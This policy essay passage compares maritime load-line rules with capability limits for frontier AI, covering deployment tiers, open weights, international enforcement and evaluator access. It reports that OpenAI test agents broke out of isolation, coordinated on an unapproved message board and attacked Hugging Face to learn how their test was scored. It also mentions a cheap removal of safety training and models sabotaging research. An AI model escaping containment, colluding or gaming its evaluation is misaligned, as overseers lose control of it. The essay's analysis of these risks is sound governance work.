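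### Different limits for different settings

The same ship has several load lines because winter seas are more dangerous than summer ones. An AI model could likewise have a lower limit in a riskier setting. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, describes separate protections for three stages. During research, OpenAI confines models to isolated environments. When its own staff use a model, OpenAI tests whether the model behaves as intended and monitors it closely. For public release, it adds protection against large-scale misuse. It also has Astra refuse a broader range of cybersecurity requests from accounts it considers high-risk.

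*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* sorts models into three tiers. Models for learning would be kept low in capability by design and open to almost anyone. Models for research and development would require registration and controls that tighten as capability rises. The most capable models would be available only to vetted organisations that accept full logging. A system's tier depends on its capability, its autonomy, the field in which it works, and its declared use and safety record. If these factors indicate different tiers, the whole system is placed in the highest. Similarly, under the load line rules, the strictest zone on a ship's route can determine how much it may load at the start.

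This scheme has five levels of autonomy, ranging from systems that only answer prompts to systems that can acquire resources, start other AI agents or change their own deployment. Two models with the same test score could therefore face different limits if one only answers questions and the other runs for days with authority over outside systems.

The device works less well for AI because the setting is hard to observe. A port officer can check a ship's location and the date, but a developer often has only the user's word about who they are and what they want. A customer may share a password or divide a harmful project into innocent-looking requests. An approved user can also switch from defending a network to attacking one within a minute, whereas a ship takes days to sail between zones.

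It is also unclear which settings are sheltered. Use inside a company can be dangerous even though the users are known and the model is not on sale. The model that broke into Hugging Face's systems was one OpenAI had not released. One of Anthropic's thresholds concerns models that have access to sensitive assets and might sabotage the work they are given, and the company expects this risk to arise first inside major AI developers. Such a model could influence how its successors are trained and the evidence people use to judge their safety. A single scale from private to public use would therefore put some dangerous settings under the loosest limit. Limits would have to depend on what a model can access and who is monitoring it.

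### A smaller margin for proven safeguards

B-60 ships get less freeboard because their designers have shown that the ships can survive flooding. Similarly, Anthropic's earlier rule allowed a model to be either well short of the threshold or past it with stronger safeguards in place. OpenAI's framework also allows the release of a model at the High level once safeguards have reduced the risk enough. This approach rewards investment in safety and lets society use a more capable model.

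Safeguards on ships and AI systems differ in how well anyone can prove that they work. A naval architect can calculate how a ship will float with a hole of a given size, and the kinds of hole a ship can suffer don't change. A developer can show that its safeguards stop the attacks it has tried, but a new method may work on every copy of the model at once, whereas a collision damages only one ship. The Code accounts for this by including the possible failure of safeguards in the margin. A developer should therefore get only partial credit for its safeguards, and that credit should lapse if testers stop trying to break them.

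The loss of the Derbyshire suggests another limit on trading safeguards for a smaller margin. The ship was allowed a smaller freeboard because it was protected against holes in the hull, but waves from above sank it. AI safeguards also protect only against particular risks. A filter that blocks requests for help with weapons does nothing if a thief copies the model, and strong protection against theft does not stop a model from misbehaving in the company's own systems. OpenAI's framework has separate standards for misuse, misbehaviour and security, which makes it easier to credit a safeguard only against the risk it addresses.

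### Retesting after changes, and the problem of open weights

The Code has a counterpart to the Convention's rule on altered ships. Developers must update their reports if further training, new tools or more computing power per answer materially change what a model can do. If the change is deliberate, they must finish the new assessment before releasing the changed version. The later version of Claude Mythos Preview shows why the rule is needed.

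A developer must also update the report at least every six months for its most capable models on the market. It may skip an update if the model has not changed, if a more capable one will replace it within a month, or if the model counts as similar to one already judged safe. Anthropic promises a general risk report every three to six months. It also promises a separate analysis within 30 days of determining that an internal model poses significantly greater risks from misbehaviour or automated research than those it has already analysed publicly. The margin must be large enough to cover growth during these intervals.

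The survey rule depends on the surveyor having authority over whoever makes an alteration. Customers can connect a model to tools that its developer has never seen, and those tools may add capability. A developer that runs the model on its own computers can still monitor its use, limit access, update the safeguards or withdraw the model. If the developer releases the weights, it loses these powers over every downloaded copy. The Code lists recall as a remedy, but nobody can recall a file from thousands of private computers.

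An assessment of the original model is also a poor guide to modified versions of it, just as a load line certificate would be worth little if each buyer could rebuild the ship in private and sail it without another survey. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* cites an experiment in which researchers removed the safety training from a 70-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 2 for less than $200 of computing power. People can then combine the altered model with others, add tools and upload the result, and someone else can alter it again.

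The sum changes in two ways for an open model. Safeguards do not reduce the margin, because users can remove them. The allowance for later gains must also cover the model's whole period of use, because nobody can withdraw it after a later check. In the worked example, the allowance was 3 points for six months. If each half-year's gain is half the one before, the total approaches 6 points, but if the gains continue at 3 points every half-year, it reaches 18 points in three years. Nobody knows which pattern is closer to the truth, so the margin for an open model has to be larger, perhaps several times larger.

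A delay between closed and open models can supply part of that margin. If open models reach a capability some months after closed ones, people can study the dangers while the developer can still withdraw the closed model, and defenders can use that model to repair their systems. At 20 points a year, a six-month delay provides 10 points of margin. But AISI found that open models' lag in cybersecurity had become shorter than the 6 to 10 months it had measured in 2025. It also warned that this finding is not a basis for predicting whether open models will match the most recent jumps. The delay results from competition and could disappear, so a regulator that wants to rely on it would have to require it.

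A strict limit on open weights would also make it harder for people to keep their data private, adapt a model to a neglected language or examine it without the developer's permission. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* would keep weights open for its lowest tier and part of the middle one, and prohibit public downloads only for the most capable models. This division is reasonable because a model far below the danger threshold can become much more capable after release and still be harmless. Being able to withdraw a model matters more for safety as the model gets closer to the threshold.

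## Could states enforce an AI limit as they enforce load lines?

A careless flag state does limited damage as long as other countries can detain its ships. An AI limit would need a similar second check, because the government that supervises a developer may also want it to stay ahead of foreign rivals. Governments already have strong powers over companies in their own territory and markets, but they have not agreed on a limit to enforce. A model is also much harder to stop at a border than a ship.

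### Who would play each part?

| Task | Ships | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Certify that the limit is right and that the owner keeps to it | Flag state | Developer's home state |
| Check foreign arrivals and turn away unsafe ones | Port state | State or bloc that controls access to a large market |
| Do the technical work | Classification society | Independent evaluator, such as METR |

A home state can send inspectors into a developer's offices, and its courts can order the company to stop. A state where the company only sells its products can't do either abroad, but it can fine the company or forbid sales. If meeting a standard costs a developer 5% of its revenue, the developer is better off complying than losing a market that supplies 6%.

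A ship carries the same hatches to every port, so a port state that requires stronger ones protects the crew everywhere the ship goes. But a developer can sell a limited model in one market and a stronger one elsewhere, and a criminal could use the stronger model to attack companies in the country that excluded it. To prevent this, that country has to examine how the developer's home state supervises everything the developer builds, not just the model sold within its own borders.

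### Certifying countries instead of companies

The closest published proposal is *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023), which recommends an International AI Organization that would certify countries rather than companies. It would check whether a country had adopted minimum standards for AI and could enforce them. Participating countries would refuse to import products made with AI from uncertified countries, and would stop selling them specialised chips.

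The proposal borrows from three existing bodies. IMO audits its member states but cannot punish them, so the pressure to comply comes from other countries, whose ports may turn away or detain ships from a state that falls short. The International Civil Aviation Organization audits countries' oversight of their airlines and publishes the results. The US aviation regulator can then bar the airlines of any country that does not meet the standards. The Financial Action Task Force, which sets standards against money laundering, examines whether countries enforce the laws they have passed and publicly lists those with weak controls.

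Each certified country would license the development and deployment of models above a compute threshold, the companies that train them, and large data centres. A developer would describe a model to its national regulator before building it, and the regulator could check that the training ran on the hardware the developer named. Data centres could not rent computing power to unlicensed companies. A small country without its own inspectors could ask the international body to monitor its companies, much as many flag states rely on classification societies.

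A country that punishes another also harms itself, so each government would prefer that another did it. Trager and colleagues suggest requiring every member to write the trade restrictions into its own law as a condition of certification. A government would then have to act to avoid enforcing them. They cite research showing that treaties with trade provisions are more likely to achieve their aims, but acknowledge that if one major market left, others could follow.

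The scheme could enforce a capability limit if its members agreed on one, but the proposal does not include a figure. Its example of a compute threshold for licensing, 10²⁴ operations, quickly became outdated and is a hundredth of the figure that California and New York now use to define a frontier model. However, the proposal says regulators would have to adjust the threshold as training methods improved.

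### What governments have agreed so far

On 29 September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes a one-page agreement that calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", such as checks by outside evaluators and supervision by an independent board. The companies also promised to develop internal controls and to try to keep their AI tools from hacking other systems, according to *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (The Straits Times, 2026). President Donald Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it is voluntary and the companies largely police themselves. Trump said he was considering a ten-person board to oversee safety, and the text leaves room for future laws.

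The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security followed on 9 November. Six countries, including France and Canada, signed it with ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) reports that the signatories promised shared warnings about serious incidents and outside testing "where appropriate", but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. Two weeks later the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, asked countries to develop a global framework for AI risks within a year, with independent oversight, according to Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026). The 1966 load line treaty took more than two years to come into force after governments adopted it.

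The European Union comes closest to acting as a port state. The AI Act applies to any developer that puts a general-purpose model on the European market, wherever the company is based. The Act's enforcement powers, which were due to start in August 2026, let the European Commission demand documents, evaluate a model itself, and require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall it. The Commission can also fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers enforce duties to assess and reduce risk. The EU has no equivalent of a load line, so an official who wanted to withdraw a model would have to argue that that model in particular was too dangerous.

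American federal law gives the government no similar general power over frontier models. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed one in *Policy on the AI Exponential* in June 2026. Developers would have to let a qualified third party test any model above a compute threshold for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could block a release if the results showed an unacceptable risk. The testers could be officials, as in aviation, or private organisations that the government authorises and inspects. The second arrangement is close to the one between flag states and classification societies.

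In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined a broader law that would also put evaluators inside the companies and set speed limits on AI that improves itself. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports a chilly reception for these ideas outside Anthropic. Rules that a market leader suggests deserve some suspicion, since they may burden its competitors more. But British shipowners also had a commercial motive when they asked Parliament to apply the load line to foreign ships, and the rule they wanted still protected foreign crews.

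### Models don't have to enter a port

A ship has to enter Rotterdam to deliver grain there, but a customer in Rotterdam can use an AI model running on a computer in another country. Anyone who obtains a copy of the model's weights can also run it almost anywhere.

The amount of hardware involved shows why this matters. The 100-billion-parameter model in the earlier example took 9 × 10²⁴ operations to train. If each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, a data centre with 1,000 chips needs about 260 days to train it:

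9 × 10²⁴ / (1,000 × 4 × 10¹⁴) = 2.25 × 10⁷ seconds

Generating each token with the finished model takes about two operations per parameter, or 2 × 10¹¹ in total. At the same efficiency, eight chips could produce 16,000 tokens a second. Trager and colleagues give 1,000 chips as an example of the size at which a data centre should need a licence. A regulator applying that rule would detect the training run but not a thief running a stolen copy of the model on eight chips.

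Import controls are also hard to apply to AI. Suppose a manufacturer in a certified country buys software for its washing machines, and the supplier wrote it with an uncertified model. A customs officer inspecting the machines couldn't tell. Trager and colleagues point to chain-of-custody records, which timber certifiers use to track wood from forest to shop, and to ways of marking digital files. Such records would work for suppliers that want to comply, but others could leave the model out of their paperwork.

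Denying market access is still a powerful sanction against large commercial developers, because their income depends on customers a government can reach: companies that sign contracts, pay by bank transfer and obey local law. It would have little effect on someone who steals model weights or shares them for free. Port states have the same problem with tankers that never call at their ports, but those tankers are easier to track than copied weights because they are few, large and visible from the air.

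### Few countries host frontier developers

Nearly all frontier developers are based in the United States or China, so an AI limit would need far fewer governments to agree than load lines do. A developer would also find it harder to change countries than a shipowner does to change flags, because it would need chips, electricity and engineers in the new country rather than just new paperwork. But a company can copy a finished model abroad in hours, so lenient countries are more likely to attract data centres that run models than laboratories that train them. Controls on chip exports would limit how many of these data centres could open.

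The disadvantage is that no other country can make up for the absence of either one. The 1966 treaty could not take effect until seven countries with large merchant fleets had joined. An AI treaty with a similar condition based on computing capacity could hardly take effect without the United States.

A home state also has reasons to be lenient. Ship registries funded by shipowners' fees have the same conflict of interest, but AI matters more to the American economy and armed forces than ship registration does to most flag states. On the day of the accord, Trump repeated his support for rapidly expanding data centres. The Straits Times reports that AI executives and investors were among the largest individual donors in 2025 to a political committee aligned with him. That doesn't prove that donations shaped the accord, but it is a reason to want a check by governments with less at stake.

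Trager and colleagues expect powerful countries to disagree about regulation, and suspect that some would use inspections to learn a rival's secrets. They would therefore leave inspections of companies mainly to national regulators. They also suggest reserving seats on the international body's board for the countries with the most advanced AI, as the International Atomic Energy Agency does for nuclear technology. These arrangements might persuade the United States and China to join, but would also give both a large say in whether their own supervision was good enough.

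### Inspectors who need the company's permission

A port officer can read a ship's draught mark from the quay without asking the owner, whereas an AI evaluator needs the developer to grant access to its systems, and the developer can set conditions on that access.

METR's 2026 assessment of Anthropic is a good test of what an outsider can learn under those conditions. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks. They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on test scores, computing power and staffing. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work.

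METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before October 2025, but said the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. Readers can't fully check this estimate, because Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence. METR had negotiated the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them. It published a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss.

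The redactions matter because the estimate is close to one of Anthropic's own thresholds, a doubling in the rate of progress because of AI. In August the company said publicly that AI was speeding up its research significantly, but "not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that Anthropic was less certain in the private version. Its central estimate was just below 2, and although it thought this more likely too high than too low, it considered a figure above 2 plausible. METR calculated from figures in the private report that one leading indicator implied 1.97.

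METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the risk of a catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. A member of the public who had only the August statement would have thought the company was safely short of that threshold.

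Outsiders therefore learned something important from the assessment that the company's own report had not told them. METR has also criticised a company it depends on for access. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's previous risk report did not adequately support its conclusion on automated research, partly because the company relied on a staff survey with a small sample and broad questions. But an evaluator that companies can refuse to admit has to be careful about offending them, even if it takes no fee. Classification societies face a similar pressure, and the Convention addresses it by making a government responsible for their work and letting officers abroad check the result.

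A law could give evaluators a right of access and penalize companies that refused it. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) supports a proposal for Congress to subpoena Anthropic and read the full assessment. Requiring Anthropic to publish everything would be harder to justify, because its stated fear that the details could speed up its rivals is reasonable. A load line certificate doesn't reveal a ship's full plans, and an AI certificate could likewise give only the measured capability, the limit and the date of the next check, as long as officials had seen the evidence and had the power to challenge it. METR already gives technical help to the European AI Office, so a regulator can get some of the necessary expertise.

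### When does a model leave port?

States can wait to enforce the Convention until a ship is about to sail, because a ship tied up in harbour seldom endangers anyone far away. Amodei's June 2026 proposal would similarly let the government block deployment, but an AI system can do harm before its developer deploys it.

In July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face while OpenAI was testing their cybersecurity skills. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated. METR's investigation, published in August, found that about 1,200 of them had communicated through an unapproved message board and that about 700 joined the attack. Their main aim seems to have been to find out how the test was scored. A rule that applied only on release would not have covered them, nor would a rule on internal use, since nobody was using the agents for ordinary work.

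The nearest equivalent to leaving port is therefore the first run in which a model can act on a computer, even if the developer believes the computer is sealed off. Testers can't measure what a model can do until they run it, so a regulator could inspect the test environment before that run. It could use training compute and pretraining loss to estimate roughly how capable the model might be and how strong its isolation should be. Whether the developer could then give the model more access would depend on the results of the first tests.

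Developers run too many experiments for an inspector to approve each one, but an inspector could approve the facility and return unannounced. Trager and colleagues describe a similar licence for data centres. Inspectors would also have to test the barriers by trying to get through them, because a setup error can make a well-designed barrier fail. Even AISI accidentally gave models extra access in one of its tests.

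Courts can also act after harm has occurred. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (2026) reports that the state called the attack a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. A large award would encourage other developers to isolate their tests better, but it would not help if the first serious escape did more damage than any company could pay for.

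### Why a careful company might want a common limit

A common limit protects careful companies from losing sales to less careful rivals. Suppose two developers each sell $10 billion a year, and each can delay its next model by three months to do more safety work. If only one waits, it loses $2 billion in sales to the other. A rushed release also risks an accident that would damage the whole industry, at an expected cost of $1.5 billion to each company. The table shows one company's gain or loss relative to both companies waiting.

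| | Rival waits | Rival rushes |
|---|---|---|
| Company waits | $0 | −$3.5 billion |
| Company rushes | +$0.5 billion | −$3 billion |

Each company is $0.5 billion better off if it rushes, whatever its rival does. Both companies therefore rush and lose $3 billion each. Both would prefer to wait, and a binding rule would let them do so.

The penalty has to outweigh the gain from cheating. In an invented example, a company gains $500 million from extra sales by breaching the limit, and inspectors catch half of all breaches. The fine would then have to exceed $1 billion. The highest fine under the AI Act for a company of the size assumed here would be $300 million, which the company might treat as a cost of doing business. An order to withdraw the model would cancel the extra sales. Detention deters shipowners for the same reason. The example suggests that an AI regulator would need the power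 to order a model's withdrawal as well as to fine its developer.

Developers have described this competitive pressure themselves. OpenAI says that in September 2026, after an agent escaped from a training environment, it paused training and testing of its most capable models "at a real competitive cost". Constantin reports that the company argues shared rules are needed to keep cautious laboratories from falling behind. Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for 'Pacing' AI Development* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive expected to give something up by putting more weight on safety, but thought this worthwhile to maintain public confidence. Lotz's *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (2026) reports that Anthropic has also delayed training.

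These cases also show that companies sometimes wait without a rule requiring it. Amodei argues that good practice can spread through competition for staff and customers. When recruits say they chose Anthropic because of a safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. This is one executive's account of his own company. The effect is also likely to be weaker for practices that burden a company heavily, such as a long delay at the frontier.

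A limit that a company sets for itself is like the mark that British shipowners had to paint from 1876, because the owners could choose its height. But Parliament required every owner to paint a mark and fined those who didn't. No American company has to obey the accord, and OpenAI's proposal for shared limits based on perplexity does not specify who would check them or what would happen to a laboratory that broke them.

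### Lock-in, rivalry and slow amendment

A legal limit might preserve a bad measure long after experts have found a better one. Amodei warns that if a company writes a fixed list of safety requirements for future models, the less important ones could easily take up 95% of its compliance effort, while the list omits some of the largest risks. He says Anthropic has seen this happen with its own voluntary policy, which it can change much more easily than Congress can change a law.

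Legislators can reduce this danger by putting the duty in the law and leaving the numbers to a regulator. Parliament did this with the freeboard tables in 1894, but in 1906 the Board of Trade allowed deeper loading without explaining its reasons to Parliament. An AI regulator with the same freedom should have to publish its evidence whenever it changes the limit, especially when raising it.

National rivalry is harder to deal with. A government that lets its ships load deeper gains some trade, but a government with more capable AI might gain a decisive military advantage. Amodei compares a war between a country with powerful AI and one three years behind to Second World War marines fighting medieval swordsmen. He thinks a complete halt to AI development is neither feasible nor desirable, and wants democracies to coordinate their safety rules while denying chips to their adversaries. OpenAI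 also says countries have a growing stake in developing the most capable systems.

A limit that two rival states both obey need not change which of them is ahead, so each could accept it if it could verify the other's compliance. Neither can do so from outside the other's data centres. Trager and colleagues propose starting with a smaller group of willing countries and using access to their markets to attract the rest. The United States and China have taken a modest first step by planning a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomes.

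None of this covers military AI. The Convention leaves out warships, and Trager and colleagues deal only with civilian systems because they expect progress on arms control to be slower. According to *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026), the AI Act excludes systems sold exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, and other countries have similar exceptions. The exception is more serious for AI than for ships. An overloaded warship mainly endangers its own crew, while a military laboratory exempt from the limit could produce a model that escapes or is stolen.

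Governments may also be too slow to keep a limit up to date. Even under tacit acceptance, a load line amendment usually comes into force two and a half years after its adoption. According to Bot Mutiny, METR estimates that scores on Anthropic's capability index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. A margin based on the old rate would therefore last only about half as long as planned.

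A treaty could avoid some of this delay by fixing only the procedure and letting a technical body set the numbers. It could also tighten the limit by default. If governments expected training methods to become twice as efficient every year, a compute limit of 10²⁵ operations could halve each year unless members voted to keep it, reaching 1.25 × 10²⁴ after three years. Delay would then make the rule stricter instead of looser, and developers would have a reason to supply evidence for changing it.

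Officials would still need a way to act against dangers that the numerical limits did not cover. The Convention lets port officers hold a ship that is manifestly unfit to sail, even if its load line is above the water. A similar power over AI would let a market state suspend a model while experts worked out a better limit. Governments could abuse this power to punish a foreign competitor or a company they disliked. Amodei's proposal therefore restricts it to four named risks and calls for protection against political favouritism. Under that restriction, officials could not act on a fifth risk until legislators had added it.
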